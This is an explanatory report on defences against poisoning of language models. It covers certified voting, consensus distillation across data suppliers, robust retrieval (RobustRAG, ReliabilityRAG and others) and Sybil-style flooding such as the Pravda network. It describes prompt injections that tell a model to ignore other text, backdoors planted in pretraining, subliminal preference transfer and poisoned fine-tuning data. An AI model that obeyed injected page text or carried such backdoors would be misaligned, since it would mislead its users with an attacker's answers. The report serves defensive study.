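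Generated text is harder to protect than a label. Each token depends on the ones before it, so changing the first word can alter everything that follows. There are also far more possible passages than labels, and many are equally acceptable. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore certifies two properties. Stability means that poisoning cannot change the text at all, and validity means that it cannot produce a particular harmful text.

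Suppose that 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. Ten choose "You", nine choose "To" and one chooses "Sure", which would begin a harmful answer. A single poisoned example could change the winner by moving one vote from "You" to "To". To make "Sure" win, however, an adversary has to change seven votes, taking some from each of the other words. After only six changes, "Sure" has seven votes and the other two words share thirteen, so one of them still has at least seven. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates the number of changes needed to make any given word win, and their certificate for a phrase is the smallest of the numbers for its words.

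They tested the method on models that learn from pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one. They divided the data into 20 parts and fine-tuned a model on each. With a plain vote, one poisoned example could not change the first six or so tokens of an average reply, but with nine poisoned examples, less than one token was protected. Validity lasted longer, as one poisoned example could not make the models continue a specified unsafe reply during the first 20 to 25 tokens, and nine could not during the first 8 or 9.

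In a larger test, the models had to choose the right software tool for a request. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on each. For the typical request, an adversary had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the system's choice. The system chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning, so the protected answers were often wrong.

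Running 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Running them at the same time would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model cut the time to about a sixth, because the models could share the rest of the computation. It also reduced accuracy to 54% and the typical certificate to 163 examples.

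Voting can also help against attacks that are too large for any certificate to cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of the preference data to make models promote a chosen subject, such as Tesla. With the data split into 20 parts, no certificate can cover more than about ten changes, and this attack poisoned far more examples. In the case where the attack worked best, voting still reduced its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%, and the rate fell in all the other cases too. Each model trained on the same share of poisoned examples as before, but a twentieth as many. This is consistent with the idea that spreading out the poison weakens it, although voting may also have helped by overruling models that promoted the subject only some of the time.

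These certificates cover the fine-tuning data but not the text used in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns language. All 500 models in the tool test started from the same pretrained model. If an attacker had planted a backdoor during pretraining, as Souly and colleagues did in their experiments, all 500 could have inherited it.

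## Can a model learn only what several datasets have in common?

Suppose a developer buys fine-tuning data from five vendors, 10,000 examples from each, and one vendor is corrupted. All 10,000 of that vendor's examples may be false. If the developer splits the data by hash and trains a model on each part, that is far more false examples than a vote among the models is guaranteed to withstand. But the developer knows which vendor sent each example, so they can train one model on each vendor's data instead. The corrupted vendor then controls only one of the five votes, however many examples it corrupts.

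### Why merging the data removes the protection

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) compares two adversaries. The first can alter a fraction ε of the examples in a single dataset. Earlier researchers had shown that, for yes-or-no classification, no method can then reliably get its error rate below 2ε, even with unlimited data and a task that a perfect classifier could solve. Corrupting 10% of the examples can therefore leave a 20% error rate. The second adversary controls a fraction ε of the suppliers and can replace everything they send. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that if ε is below half, a method exists whose error approaches the best possible as each supplier provides more data.

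To get this benefit, the developer has to use the record of which supplier sent which data. Suppose an adversary corrupts a fifth of the suppliers, and the developer merges all the data before training. Then for any training method and any amount of data, there is some task on which the adversary can push the error above 3% with a probability of more than one in twenty, even though a perfect classifier exists.

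The method of Konstantinov and colleagues compares the suppliers before it merges anything:

1. For each pair of datasets, find the model whose error rates on the two differ most. This difference is the discrepancy between the two suppliers.
2. Trust a supplier if its discrepancy with at least half of the other suppliers is below a threshold.
3. Train a model on all the data from the trusted suppliers.

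If two of five suppliers are corrupted, a supplier's data is included only if it is close to the data of two of the other four. An honest supplier meets this condition because its data is close to that of the other two honest suppliers, as long as all three provide enough data. A corrupted supplier has only one other corrupted supplier to match, so its data must also be close to an honest supplier's. No model can then perform very differently on its data and on honest data, so including it does little harm. The method works even if the number of corrupted suppliers is unknown.

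With *h* honest suppliers who each provide *k* examples, the model's error exceeds the best possible by at most about

1/√(*hk*) + ε/√*k*,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound has the same form as the one for training with corrupted workers. For twenty suppliers with 10,000 examples each, two of them corrupted, it comes to about 0.0034. An honest supplier that trained only on its own data would have a bound of 0.01, so it gains by sharing even though two of the others are corrupted.

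Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that if the fraction of corrupted suppliers stays the same, adding more suppliers cannot remove all the error unless each supplier also provides more data.

### Why larger batches limit the damage

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) studies a simpler problem that shows where ε/√*k* comes from. A company wants to learn from millions of phones which word people mean when they type another by mistake. Each phone provides a batch of only *k* examples, and an adversary controls a fraction ε of the phones.

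Suppose people mean "their" half the time and the adversary controls 1% of the phones. If each phone reports one example, the adversary's phones can all report "their" without any looking odd, which shifts the estimate by 0.5 percentage points. If each phone reports 100 examples, honest phones will report "their" about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5. The company can easily reject a phone that reports it 100 times, so the adversary has to stay near 55, and the shift falls to about 0.05 points. With 10,000 examples per phone, it falls to about 0.005 points.

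Qiao and Valiant proved that an error of ε/√*k* is the best possible, up to a constant factor, even with an unlimited number of phones. If honest people's habits also differ from the average by up to η, a further error of about η remains, however large the batches are.

Their more general algorithm estimates the probability of every possible set of words, so its running time grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary. They left open whether an efficient method exists, and *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) took up that question.

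### Comparing suppliers with a trusted sample

A developer who has a small trusted dataset can do without an honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measured the discrepancy *dᵢ* between each supplier's data and the trusted data, then gave each supplier a weight *wᵢ* in training. The weights add up to 1 and minimise

Σ *wᵢdᵢ* + λ√(Σ *wᵢ*²/*kᵢ*),

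where *kᵢ* is the number of examples from supplier *i*. The discrepancy term favours suppliers whose data resemble the trusted data. The square root favours using as many examples as possible. The developer sets the balance, λ, by testing on the trusted data.

Nobody can try every possible model to find a discrepancy, so for yes-or-no tasks the program reverses all the labels in one dataset and trains a single classifier on both. If the classifier succeeds, it matches the original labels in one dataset and contradicts them in the other, so the discrepancy is large.

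Konstantinov and Lampert tested the weighting method on classifying reviews of 957 Amazon products as positive or negative, using 100 trusted reviews of one product and 100 reviews of each of the others. Its average error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone, 31.2% for merging all the reviews, and about 33% for taking medians of separately trained models. The advantage was clearer on animal photographs from 59 suppliers. With 50 suppliers corrupted, weighting did significantly better than merging in 468 of 510 tests and never did significantly worse.

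The corrupted suppliers in these tests provided data such as blurred photographs and shuffled labels, and did not try to hide the corruption. A careful adversary could hide a small attack, because discrepancy measures average error. If a supplier alters 1% of its examples, no model's error rate on that supplier's data can change by more than one percentage point. With 10,000 examples, honest datasets differ by about that much by chance, so roughly 100 poisoned examples could go unnoticed. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning.

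Excluding a supplier on weak evidence also has a downside. Zhang, Wang and Tian (2026), in *ALIVE*, considered suppliers who all label some of the same items. Their system reduces a supplier's share of the next batch after an early warning, but excludes it permanently only after a random audit shows, with statistical confidence, that it disagrees with the majority unusually often. Reaching that confidence takes many items. With four suppliers and a 5% risk of a false exclusion, the basic version still has a margin of error of 15 percentage points after 384 items. Zhang and colleagues did not treat disagreement as proof of error, because the majority may be wrong.

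### Keeping only the changes that suit every dataset

A supplier's data may be mostly good but still train one unwanted behaviour into a model. A developer can try to make the model learn only what other datasets support, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole dataset.

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz et al., 2020) illustrates the idea with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has red arrows drawn in it that show the solutions, and the other has the solutions written in by hand. A learner could solve every puzzle by following the arrows in the first book and the handwriting in the second, or by learning to play chess. Learning chess is the only approach that is useful in both books, and the only one that will help with a third.

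Ordinary training averages the gradients, so a pattern found in only one dataset still affects the model. Parascandolo and colleagues proposed a rule called the AND-mask. For each parameter, the program computes a separate gradient on each of *n* datasets and counts how many are positive and how many are negative. If the two counts differ by at least τ*n*, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1, the program updates the parameter with the average gradient. Otherwise it leaves the parameter unchanged. With five datasets and τ = 0.6, at least four gradients must have the same sign.

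The rule is effective against patterns the datasets do not share. If ten datasets have unrelated gradients for a parameter, all ten gradients have the same sign only about 0.2% of the time. Parascandolo and colleagues reported that the rule prevented a model from memorising random labels on CIFAR-10, where there was nothing shared to learn. It also improved a game-playing model's performance on new levels.

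The rule was designed to produce models that work in new conditions, and it has gaps as a defence against an adversary. When the signs agree, the average gradient still includes the corrupted dataset's contribution at full size. *SAND-mask* (2021) reduces this problem by making smaller updates to a parameter when its gradients differ in size. A parameter in a language model also affects many behaviours, so two datasets can push it in the same direction for unrelated reasons.

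### Multi-Source Consensus Distillation

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini et al., 2026) compares what models do after training instead of how their parameters change. It covers side effects as well as deliberate poisoning. In one case it cites, researchers fine-tuned a model on bird names, overlooking that the names were archaic, and the model behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century. Another team collecting bird names would probably not make the same mistake, so models trained on the two datasets should share a knowledge of birds but not the old-fashioned behaviour.

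The method, Multi-Source Consensus Distillation (MSCD), relies on two assumptions:

- **Attributable sources:** the developer knows which supplier provided each example.
- **Support margin:** more suppliers teach the wanted skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour.

Four suppliers could all be corrupted and still provide the support margin, as long as they all taught the skill and each taught a different unwanted behaviour.

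Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of others, its teachers. MSCD has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each supplier's dataset. These copies are the teachers.
2. Collect the prompts from all the datasets, discard the original answers and generate new ones. At each step, give every teacher the same prompt and the same text so far, combine their probabilities for the next token with a consensus rule, and pick a token from the result.
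3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the prompts and the new answers. This copy is the student.

The developer does not train the student on the suppliers' original answers or copy any teacher's parameters into it. After training, the developer has to run only the student instead of all the teachers.

### Why averaging is not enough

Training one model on the merged data, with a penalty that grows as its predictions move away from each teacher's, would be simpler, but Narang and colleagues showed that such a penalty does not enforce agreement. The usual measure of distance between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on which distribution comes first. With two teachers, the penalty is smallest at the ordinary average of their probabilities in one order, and at their geometric mean (the square root of the product, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1)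 in the other. In both cases, if one teacher makes a token much more likely and the other leaves it unchanged, the student keeps part of the increase.

Suppose a model has just answered a question and can continue with a joke, a remark about eagles or a plain ending. Both teachers have learned to tell jokes, but only Teacher 1 has learned to mention eagles.

| | Joke | Eagle | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
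| Base model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Geometric mean | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Minimum rule | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Base-relative rule | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The average makes "eagle" more than four times as likely as in the base model. The minimum rule takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives each token, here 0.50, 0.05 and 0.10, and divides each by their sum, 0.65. Teacher 2's low probability for "eagle" therefore keeps theَresult low, although the division raises it slightly above the base model's 0.05.

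The base-relative rule compares each teacher's probability for a token with the base model's. If all the teachers changed the probability in the same direction, the rule applies the smallest of their changes. Otherwise it keeps the base model's probability. Both teachers raised "joke", by 0.40 and 0.50, so the rule raises it by 0.40, from 0.10 to 0.50. Both lowered "plain", by 0.75 and 0.50, so the rule lowers it by 0.50, from 0.85 to 0.35. Only one teacher changed "eagle", so it stays at 0.05. These three values add up to 0.90, and dividing each by 0.90 gives the last row. With two teachers, the rule amounts to taking the median of the base model's probability and the two teachers' probabilities.

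The two rules differ most when the teachers share little. In another example from Narang and colleagues, the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. One teacher gives them 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03, and the other gives 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. The minimums add up to only 0.13, so rescaling multiplies them nearly eightfold. The first token gets 0.38, although neither teacher gave it more than 0.15. The teachers move each token's probability in opposite directions from the base, so the base-relative rule returns the base model's probabilities.

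### Skills that some suppliers omit or word differently

Under both rules, any one supplier can block useful behaviour as well as harmful behaviour. Narang and colleagues added a quorum rule to address this. With a quorum of *q*, a token's score is the *q*-th largest of the probabilities the teachers give it. If four teachers give a token 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01, its score is 0.01 under the minimum rule but 0.5 with a quorum of three. The quorum should be larger than the number of suppliers that share any unwanted behaviour, but no larger than the number that teach the desired skill.

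In one test, three of four suppliers taught a model to end its answers with a line beginning "Joke:". The fourth supplier's data had no jokes. The minimum rule produced the joke line in none of 128 answers, while a quorum of three produced it in 104. A student trained on the quorum's answers produced it in 115.

Suppliers may also teach the same thing in different words. Semantic smoothing allows for this by having each teacher write several short continuations at every step. A separate program turns each continuation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If continuations from two teachers are close in meaning, the first token of each gains some probability in the other teacher's distribution. The consensus rule then combines the adjusted distributions.

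When one supplier used "Joke:" and another used "Humor:", the minimum rule produced either marker in only 5 of 128 answers. Smoothing raised this to 111, and students trained on the smoothed answers produced one in 110. However, the program had first cut any continuation that began with a label down to just the label, so it only had to recognise that "joke" and "humor" are similar. Recognising that two differently worded paragraphs give the same advice would be much harder.

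### What the students learned

In the simplest experiment, Narang and colleagues used the minimum rule to train an 8-billion-parameter student with two teachers. Both taught it to end each answer with a joke, but one also taught it to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The student ended 301 of 320 answers with the joke and began none with either prefix. With eight teachers, each with its own prefix, the student kept the joke in 117 of 128 answers and again used no prefixes.

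In another experiment, Narang and colleagues tested subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that appear unrelated to it. They followed the method of Cloud and colleagues, who had a model with a hidden preference for an animal write sequences of numbers, filtered the sequences, and trained another model on them. The second model acquired the preference. Someone inspecting the data would see only numbers, so filtering out suspicious examples offers little protection.

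Narang and colleagues built one dataset with a hidden preference for pandas and another with a hidden preference for eagles, and added joke training to both. The student learned from answers generated by the two teachers trained on these datasets, which could have passed on the preferences, but it showed no clear increase in either. When asked for its favourite animal, it named pandas in 103 of 2,000 answers and eagles in 352 of 1,800, compared with 92 and 357 for the base model, a difference small enough to be chance. The student kept the joke line in 86% of answers. Merging the datasets, or averaging the teachers' parameter changes, preserved more of the animal preferences.

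They also tried the consensus rules on two larger commercial models, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Kimi K2.6, using different written instructions instead of fine-tuning. On Kimi K2.6, the instructions increased how often the model named the preferred animal by 34 to 41 percentage points. Under the base-relative rule, the increase was 1.5 points, and every answer still included the joke that both sets of instructions requested.

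The most practical experiment combined a useful skill with dangerous advice. Four teachers learned to classify short user requests by intent, such as setting an alarm. They also trained on medical questions, some with good answers and some with bad ones. The table shows how many of 80 medical answers were bad for each number of teachers trained on bad advice.

| Method | One bad teacher of four | Two | Three |
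|---|---|---|---|
| Merging the datasets | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Averaging parameter changes | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student of the base-relative rule | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Every method classified between 85% and 88% of the requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model, so the base-relative rule removed most of the bad advice without losing the skill. It did slightly worse than the minimum rule on a harder measure that also required the details of each request to be right, scoring 59 to 60% compared with 62 to 64%.

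### When enough teachers share a fault

The quorum rule failed as the number of bad teachers rose. Three bad teachers could meet the quorum of three by themselves, and 36 of 80 answers were bad. This was slightly worse than merging the datasets and not much better than the bad teachers on their own, which gave 39 to 46 bad answers.

The result for two bad teachers is more surprising. The quorum of three was larger than the number of teachers that shared the fault, as Narang and colleagues recommend, yet 13 answers were still bad. Teachers trained on good advice gave only 2 to 5 bad answers. One possible reason is that the rule compares tokens rather than advice. A harmful sentence can consist of words that each have some probability under the good teachers, and rescaling makes those words more likely. The minimum rule has the same weakness and also gave 13 bad answers. With only 80 answers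 to 16 different questions, small differences in the table mean little, but these increases are too large to dismiss.

The base-relative rule did well with three bad teachers because a single good teacher made it fall back on the base model, which gave bad advice in only one of 80 answers. The rule therefore depends on the base model being trustworthy. If an attacker had planted a backdoor during pretraining, falling back on the base model could restore the backdoor.

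Distillation did not always preserve the protection. In a separate test with five bad teachers and one good one, the base-relative rule gave 5 bad medical answers out of 320, compared with 28 for merging the data. The student distilled from the rule's outputs gave 12, and answers with the joke line fell from 251 to 203. Narang and colleagues cautioned that distillation may not explain the whole gap, because other conditions also differed.

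The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Extending the method to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its outputs, remains future work. No experiment planted a backdoor that needed a trigger, and no supplier adapted its data to the consensus rule. An adversary who knew the developer required unanimity could block a skill by leaving it out of one dataset, just as the supplier whose data had no jokes did.

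The suppliers were also artificial. In the joke experiments, a single model had written all the answers, and two of the datasets shared 681 of their 1,000 prompts. In the medical experiment, all the teachers had the same intent examples, and the bad teachers differed from one another only in their random seeds. These similarities make agreement on the useful skill easier than it would be among real vendors, whose data would differ in coverage and wording. The experiments also do not show whether real vendors' faults would be as distinct as "Eagle:" and "Topaz:". Vendors who generate their data with the same model could pass on the same hidden preference, and one company selling under three names could supply a quorum of three by itself.

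## Can web pages be cross-checked when one actor can run many sites?

A developer who buys training data knows which vendor sent each file, but chatbots that search the web use pages that anyone can publish. They rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for pages relevant to the user's question and gives their text to the model along with the question. This lets the model use information newer than its training data. But an attacker may be able to change its answers by getting a false page into the search results, without poisoning any training data.

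Ordinary RAG joins all the pages into one long text, so nothing limits the influence of any one page. A false page can assert that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in the world, or it can contain a prompt injection, which is text written as an instruction to the model, such as an order to ignore everything else and give a particular answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested such attacks on Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model. When one page in ten contained a prompt injection, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions about recent news and the right answer to 1%.

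### Answering from each page separately

Xiang and colleagues proposed a defence called RobustRAG, which treats each page as a source with one vote. Voting on whole answers would not work, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings of text. One version of RobustRAG therefore votes on keywords:

1. Ask the model the question once for each page, showing it only that page. Tell it to reply "I don't know" if the page has no relevant information.
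2. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting a word only once per answer however often it appears.
3. Keep the words that appear in enough of the answers.
4. Give the model the question and the remaining words, in alphabetical order and without any of the pages, and ask for a final answer.

For short answers, the quorum for a word was three answers or a fifth of all the answers other than "I don't know", whichever was smaller. Suppose ten pages produce seven answers that mention Everest, one that mentions Fuji and two that are "I don't know". A fifth of eight is 1.6, so a word must appear in at least two answers, which keeps "Everest" and removes "Fuji".

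A list of keywords loses most of the content of a long answer, so a second version combines the pages' predictions for each token as the model writes. The program computes a separate probability distribution for each page and adds them up. If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold η, the program picks it. Otherwise, the program picks the token the model would have chosen without any pages. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a false page can add at most 1 to any token's total. If nine accurate pages give "Everest" a total of 7.2 and "Fuji" 0.1, one false page can raise "Fuji" only to 1.1.

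### What RobustRAG guarantees

Xiang and colleagues assumed that an attacker can write a limited number of the retrieved pages and place them anywhere in the ranking. Each false page pushes one honest page off the bottom of the list. If one of ten retrieved pages is false, the certificate therefore depends on the nine highest-ranked honest pages.

Suppose a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least two answers. Words in two or more honest answers are kept whatever the attacker does, and words in none are dropped. The attacker controls only the words that appear in exactly one honest answer, because the answer from the false page can repeat them. If there are three such words, there are 2³ = 8 possible keyword lists. The certification program runs the model on all eight and certifies the question only if every result is right. If there are more than 15 such words, the program stops and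 counts the question as unprotected.

For token voting with a threshold of η = 0, the honest pages' leading token is safe if its lead is larger than the number of false pages, because each false page can add a vote to the runner-up but cannot take one from the leader. With a higher threshold, the attacker can sometimes choose whether the model writes the leading token or the one it would have written without any pages. The certification program then has to follow both possibilities, and the certified quality is that of the worst text it finds.

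These calculations need the honest pages and the right answer as inputs, so a search company could not attach a certificate to a live reply. They measure how well the method resists attack on a set of test questions. The table shows results for Mistral-7B, another small model, on 100 questions about recent news, with ten pages from Google Search.

| | Ordinary RAG, % | Keyword voting, % | Token voting, % |
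|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no attack | 69 | 71 | 62 |
| Guaranteed correct with one false page | 0 | 38 | 37 |
| Correct under prompt injection | 5 | 72 | 57 |
| Attacker's answer under prompt injection | 66 | 15 | 5 |
| Correct with false facts on one page | 16 | 72 | 56 |
| Attacker's answer with false facts on one page | 80 | 15 | 11 |

Keyword voting gave the right answer to 72% of questions under both attacks but could guarantee it for only 38%. Its accuracy against the strongest possible attack must lie between those figures. Although RobustRAG generates ten separate answers, it took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, because the model reads just one page for each answer.

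When five of the ten pages were false, the guarantee disappeared. The limit can be lower in practice because many honest pages don't help answer the question, and Xiang and colleagues pointed out that the useful honest pages have to outnumber the false ones. If only three of ten pages contain the answer, three false pages are enough to remove the guarantee. Two may be enough under the settings above, since two pages that mention "Fuji" give it enough votes to reach the final list. A higher quorum would exclude "Fuji", but would also exclude true words that few pages mention.

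### Later methods

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions instead of shared words. The program also gets a separate answer from each page, then uses a second model to check whether each pair of answers is contradictory. It finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives those pages to the main model in full. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked pages. For up to 20 pages, a program can check every possible set, at most about a million, in milliseconds.

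Keeping whole pages especially helps with long answers. When GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote biographies without an attack, it scored 80 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 61 with RobustRAG's keyword version. With a prompt injection in the top-ranked page, the scores fell to 78 and 60. The gap was smaller for short questions about recent news, where 70% of answers were correct with ReliabilityRAG under the same attack and 68% with RobustRAG.

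Shen and colleagues proved that if at most a fifth of the pages are false, the chance of selecting a false page shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. The proof requires the second model to judge contradictions accurately. With *m* honest pages, the model must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than 1/(2*m*) of the time. This limit gets stricter as honest pages are added, falling from about 6% for eight to about 0.6% for eighty.

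*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that votes among groups of pages. The program converts each group into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the smallest region that contains more than half of the groups, and uses the group at the centre of that region. The method requires most groups to be free of false pages, which is harder to achieve with larger groups. If two of ten pages are false, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, which is a majority, but only 56 of the 120 possible groups of three are clean.

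Tan and colleagues reported that when a fifth of the retrieved pages were false, their method was 71% accurate on MS MARCO, a standard set of search questions, and gave the attacker's answer only 1% of the time. They guarantee a limit on how far false pages can move the combined meaning, but not that the model's answer will be right.

A false page may also affect a model's internal calculations differently from honest pages. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate small model on the question with and without each page and records how the model's internal values change. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the topic, and computes the geometric median of what remains. It then discards pages far from this median and gives the main model at most half of the pages. The paper's proof assumes that false pages are a minority and that their effects differ clearly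 from those of honest pages.

Quan and colleagues also retested RobustRAG on newer models. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with one false page in ten. Natural Questions contains ordinary search questions, and HotpotQA's questions require facts from several pages.

| Method | Natural Questions: correct, % | Attacker's answer, % | HotpotQA: correct, % | Attacker's answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
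| Ordinary RAG | 56 | 38 | 43 | 51 |
| RobustRAG | 68 | 6 | 64 | 23 |
| RAGSentinel | 68 | 3 | 60 | 6 |

RobustRAG did worse on HotpotQA because a model that sees one page at a time cannot combine facts from two. RAGSentinel resisted the attack better, but it discards many honest pages. With no attack, it reduced the same model's accuracy on MS MARCO from 86% to 72%. In a separate test with Mistral-7B, it kept the attacker's success rate below 14% with up to two false pages. With four or more, it gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one.

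### When one actor supplies the majority

All of these methods assume that false pages are a minority, and Xiang and colleagues considered it unlikely that an attacker could compromise all the top search results. But an attacker can register new domain names for a few dollars each and publish the same claim on all of them, without breaking into anyone's site. The certificates discussed at the start of this report prove that somebody controls a domain, but not that two domains have different owners.

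John Douceur of Microsoft Research analysed this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Participants in an open network know each other only through messages, and one computer can send messages under many names. Douceur argued that a central authority can prevent this by certifying identities, but that participants have no practical way to prevent it themselves.

To limit false identities, a system could require every participant to solve a puzzle that takes a computer an hour. An attacker with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could still pose as fifty participants. Everyone would also have to solve the puzzle during the same hour, or the attacker could use one computer to qualify under one name after another. The system could instead admit anyone for whom several existing members vouch. But an attacker with enough false identities to meet that requirement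 can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Websites that link to one another to improve their search ranking exploit the same weakness.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, measured what happens when one attacker writes six of ten pages. For each of 500 questions, they used a language model to write six short passages supporting the same false answer. They gave these to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model, along with two passages that supported the right answer and two others. The six false passages were nearly identical in one version of the test and worded differently from each other in the other version.

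| Six false passages | Right answer, % | Attacker's answer, % | No answer, % | Some other answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 16.4 | 4.0 | 38.2 | 41.4 |
| Reworded | 19.2 | 22.8 | 30.8 | 27.2 |

The attacker's answer appeared almost six times as often when the passages looked independent. The nearly identical passages still did damage, since the model rarely gave the right answer in either version. Lee and Kim counted only exact matches as right, which lowers all the scores in both rows.

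Rewording also hides the passages from simple filters. A filter that flagged passages with at least 60% of their words in common caught every set of near-copies but none of the reworded sets. At one setting, a filter that compared meanings caught 85.8% of the reworded sets, but it also wrongly flagged 1.8% of pairs of honest passages on the same topic. Ten pages form 45 pairs, so if errors on different pairs were independent, this filter would flag at least one honest pair in more than half of searches that return ten pages. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to 0.2% of pairs but caught only 2% of the reworded sets.

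### The Pravda network

The largest known attempt at something like this is Pravda, a group of hundreds of automated news sites that spreads Russian propaganda in many languages. According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, it publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year, most of which people never read. Researchers who call this "LLM grooming" believe the articles are meant for search engines and the programs that collect training data.

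Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from the network's German site and reached the same conclusion about their purpose. Centrum.cz reports that the site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, some containing invented stories, faked photographs or translation errors. About 80% of its sources were channels on the messaging service Telegram, some of which belonged to Russian state media. A large number of articles is therefore weak evidence that many independent sources support a claim.

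Researchers disagree about how much the network's millions of articles affect chatbots, and the volume alone doesn't prove an effect. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on false claims the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard chose claims it knew were on the network and worded some questions to invite a false answer, so its test shows that chatbots can repeat such claims, but not how often they mislead ordinary users or whether they would have answered correctly if the network had not existed.

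Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues published a small study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* with much lower figures. About 5% of the chatbots' answers repeated false claims, and about 8% referred to the network's sites, sometimes to debunk them. The researchers blamed gaps in coverage. If reliable outlets have written almost nothing about a claim, a search for it will mostly find the sites that spread it.

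A case from Estonia fits that explanation. When a journalist at the newspaper *Postimees* asked ChatGPT about a local treason case and a local activist, it repeatedly cited the Russian state news agency TASS, which Centrum.cz describes as the network's main source of content. English-language outlets had little reason to cover either subject in detail.

In NDR's own test in 2026, the chatbots also rarely cited the Pravda network, naming it as a source in 2 of 30 queries. With so few queries, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 22%, so the result is compatible with the 8% that Alyukov and colleagues found. Counting citations can miss some of the network's influence, because a model might have learned a claim from its training data or might cite a page that took the claim from the network. The journalists warned that the network also uses Wikipedia in this way.

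The two explanations are compatible, since flooding the web works best where there is little else to find, but they lead to different remedies. If volume is the main problem, search companies should remove or merge the network's pages. If gaps are the main problem, removing those pages would leave the chatbot with nothing to cite, and it would have to abstain until somebody published a reliable account. Cross-checking cannot fill such a gap, because there are no honest pages to form a majority.

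Chatbots can also repeat propaganda without a flood of articles. In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the European Union has sanctioned. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them. In one case, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations and cited the foundation as its source.

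These percentages cover all the answers, so the questions must all have been about the foundation's claims. Like NewsGuard's test, the study therefore measures what happens when a user raises a false claim, not how often false claims appear in ordinary use. It doesn't settle the dispute about the Pravda network, because it tested claims from a different organisation. But it suggests that many answers depend on a single source, and that users often can't tell which one.

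### Detecting copies from shared errors

If several sites copy from one another, they should count as one vote. Similar wording can reveal copying, but attackers can reword their pages. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed looking for shared mistakes. Agreement on true facts is weak evidence of copying, since accurate sources often agree anyway. But there are many ways to be wrong, so two independent sources will rarely make the same mistake.

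Suppose two sites each get 20% of facts wrong, and each fact has ten equally likely wrong values. The table compares how likely each kind of agreement is if the sites are independent and if one copies everything from the other.

| Agreement on one fact | Independent sites | One site copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the true value | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Both have the same wrong value | 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.004 | 0.2 | 50 |

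A shared error is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than a shared truth. Three shared errors multiply the odds of copying by 50³ = 125,000, while three shared truths only about double them. The translation errors on the Pravda network's German site would be good evidence of copying if they also appeared on a supposedly independent site.

The method requires knowing which values are wrong, which is what the program is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues solved this by having the program work in rounds. It estimates the true values by voting, uses those estimates to detect copying, reduces the weight of the copies' votes and then estimates the true values again. A group of copies can lose the vote even if it outnumbers the honest sources, as long as the copies share enough mistakes on other subjects.

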